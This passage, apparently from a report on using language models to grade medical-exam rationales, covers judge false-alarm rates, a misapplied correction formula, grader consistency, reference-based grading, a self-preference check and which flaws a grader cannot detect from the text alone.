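Out of 1,000 rationales, about 143 are flawed, and the judge flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 sound ones, so 43% of its flags are false alarms. The formula gives the right corrected total but can't identify which flags are wrong. A hospital could use this judge to compare two systems, but someone would need to read each flagged rationale before rejecting it.

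When most rationales are sound, the result depends heavily on how often the grader passes sound ones. The table varies this rate and keeps the example's other two figures fixed.

| Sound rationales that the judge passes | Estimated share flawed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0% |
| 85% | 8% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 95% | 20% |

A tester would need expert labels for about 140 sound rationales to estimate this rate to within about five points. Nobody has measured the error rates of the judge that graded the Spanish residency exam rationales, so the correction can't be applied to the wrong-reason rates from that exam.

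The error rates must also come from the same kind of material as the score. Li and colleagues applied a version of this formula, which they credit to Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), to their judges' accuracy. Of 35 corrected values, 30 came out above 100%, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on omissions went from 95% to 174%. They had measured the judges' error rates on the full set of questions and then applied them to easier subsets. The same mistake could also produce a believable number, which a tester would be less likely to notice.

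### The case for using model judges

Model judges can grade far more answers than a panel of specialists could. Li and colleagues collected about 129,000 verdicts for one study, working from a single laptop through commercial services.

Model graders can also be fairly consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92% of the runs gave the most common result. People often agree with each other less. The crowdworkers' alpha of 0.13 is an extreme example, and even the physicians who audited GPT-4V agreed only moderately about its image descriptions. But the 92% measures how often a grader repeats its own judgment, which is different from agreement between people, and a grader can repeat the same mistake every time.

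Third, model judges can do well when they have something to compare a response with. Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answer, the faulty one and the type of error before it checked an explanation, so it didn't have to find the flaw itself. It agreed with the annotator on all 17 explanations about made-up facts and on 36 of 42 about omissions. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, even a very small model could match free-text answers to a reference.

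A reference can lead a judge to reject valid explanations, though. Sonnet was instructed to reject any explanation that identified an error other than the planted one, even if that error was real. Someone also has to write the reference first, which is practical for an exam question but usually not for a new patient.

Sonnet 4.6 showed no sign of favoring explanations from its own model family. It accepted 50% of the 26 explanations in the sample that came from other Claude models, while GPT-4o accepted 69% and the annotator 73%. The sample is small, but the check is easy to repeat by having a person and a model from another company grade the same responses.

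### What a grader cannot learn from the text

A better grader can find more of the visible flaws in a rationale, but some properties depend on information the rationale doesn't contain. For the pneumonia question, the grader would need the following.

| What the grader has | What it can judge |
|---|---|
| The rationale alone | Whether the steps contradict each other and whether the conclusion follows from them |
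| The X-ray and case notes too | Whether the rationale describes this patient correctly |
| A textbook or an expert's explanation too | Whether the medical claims are true and whether something important is missing |
| The model's answers after someone swaps the X-ray or removes a hint | Whether the answer depended on the X-ray or the hint |

Radiologists could not settle the question in the last row by reading the rationale, no matter how many of them read it. But once someone replaces the image and asks the model again, even a person with no medical training can see whether the answer letter changed.
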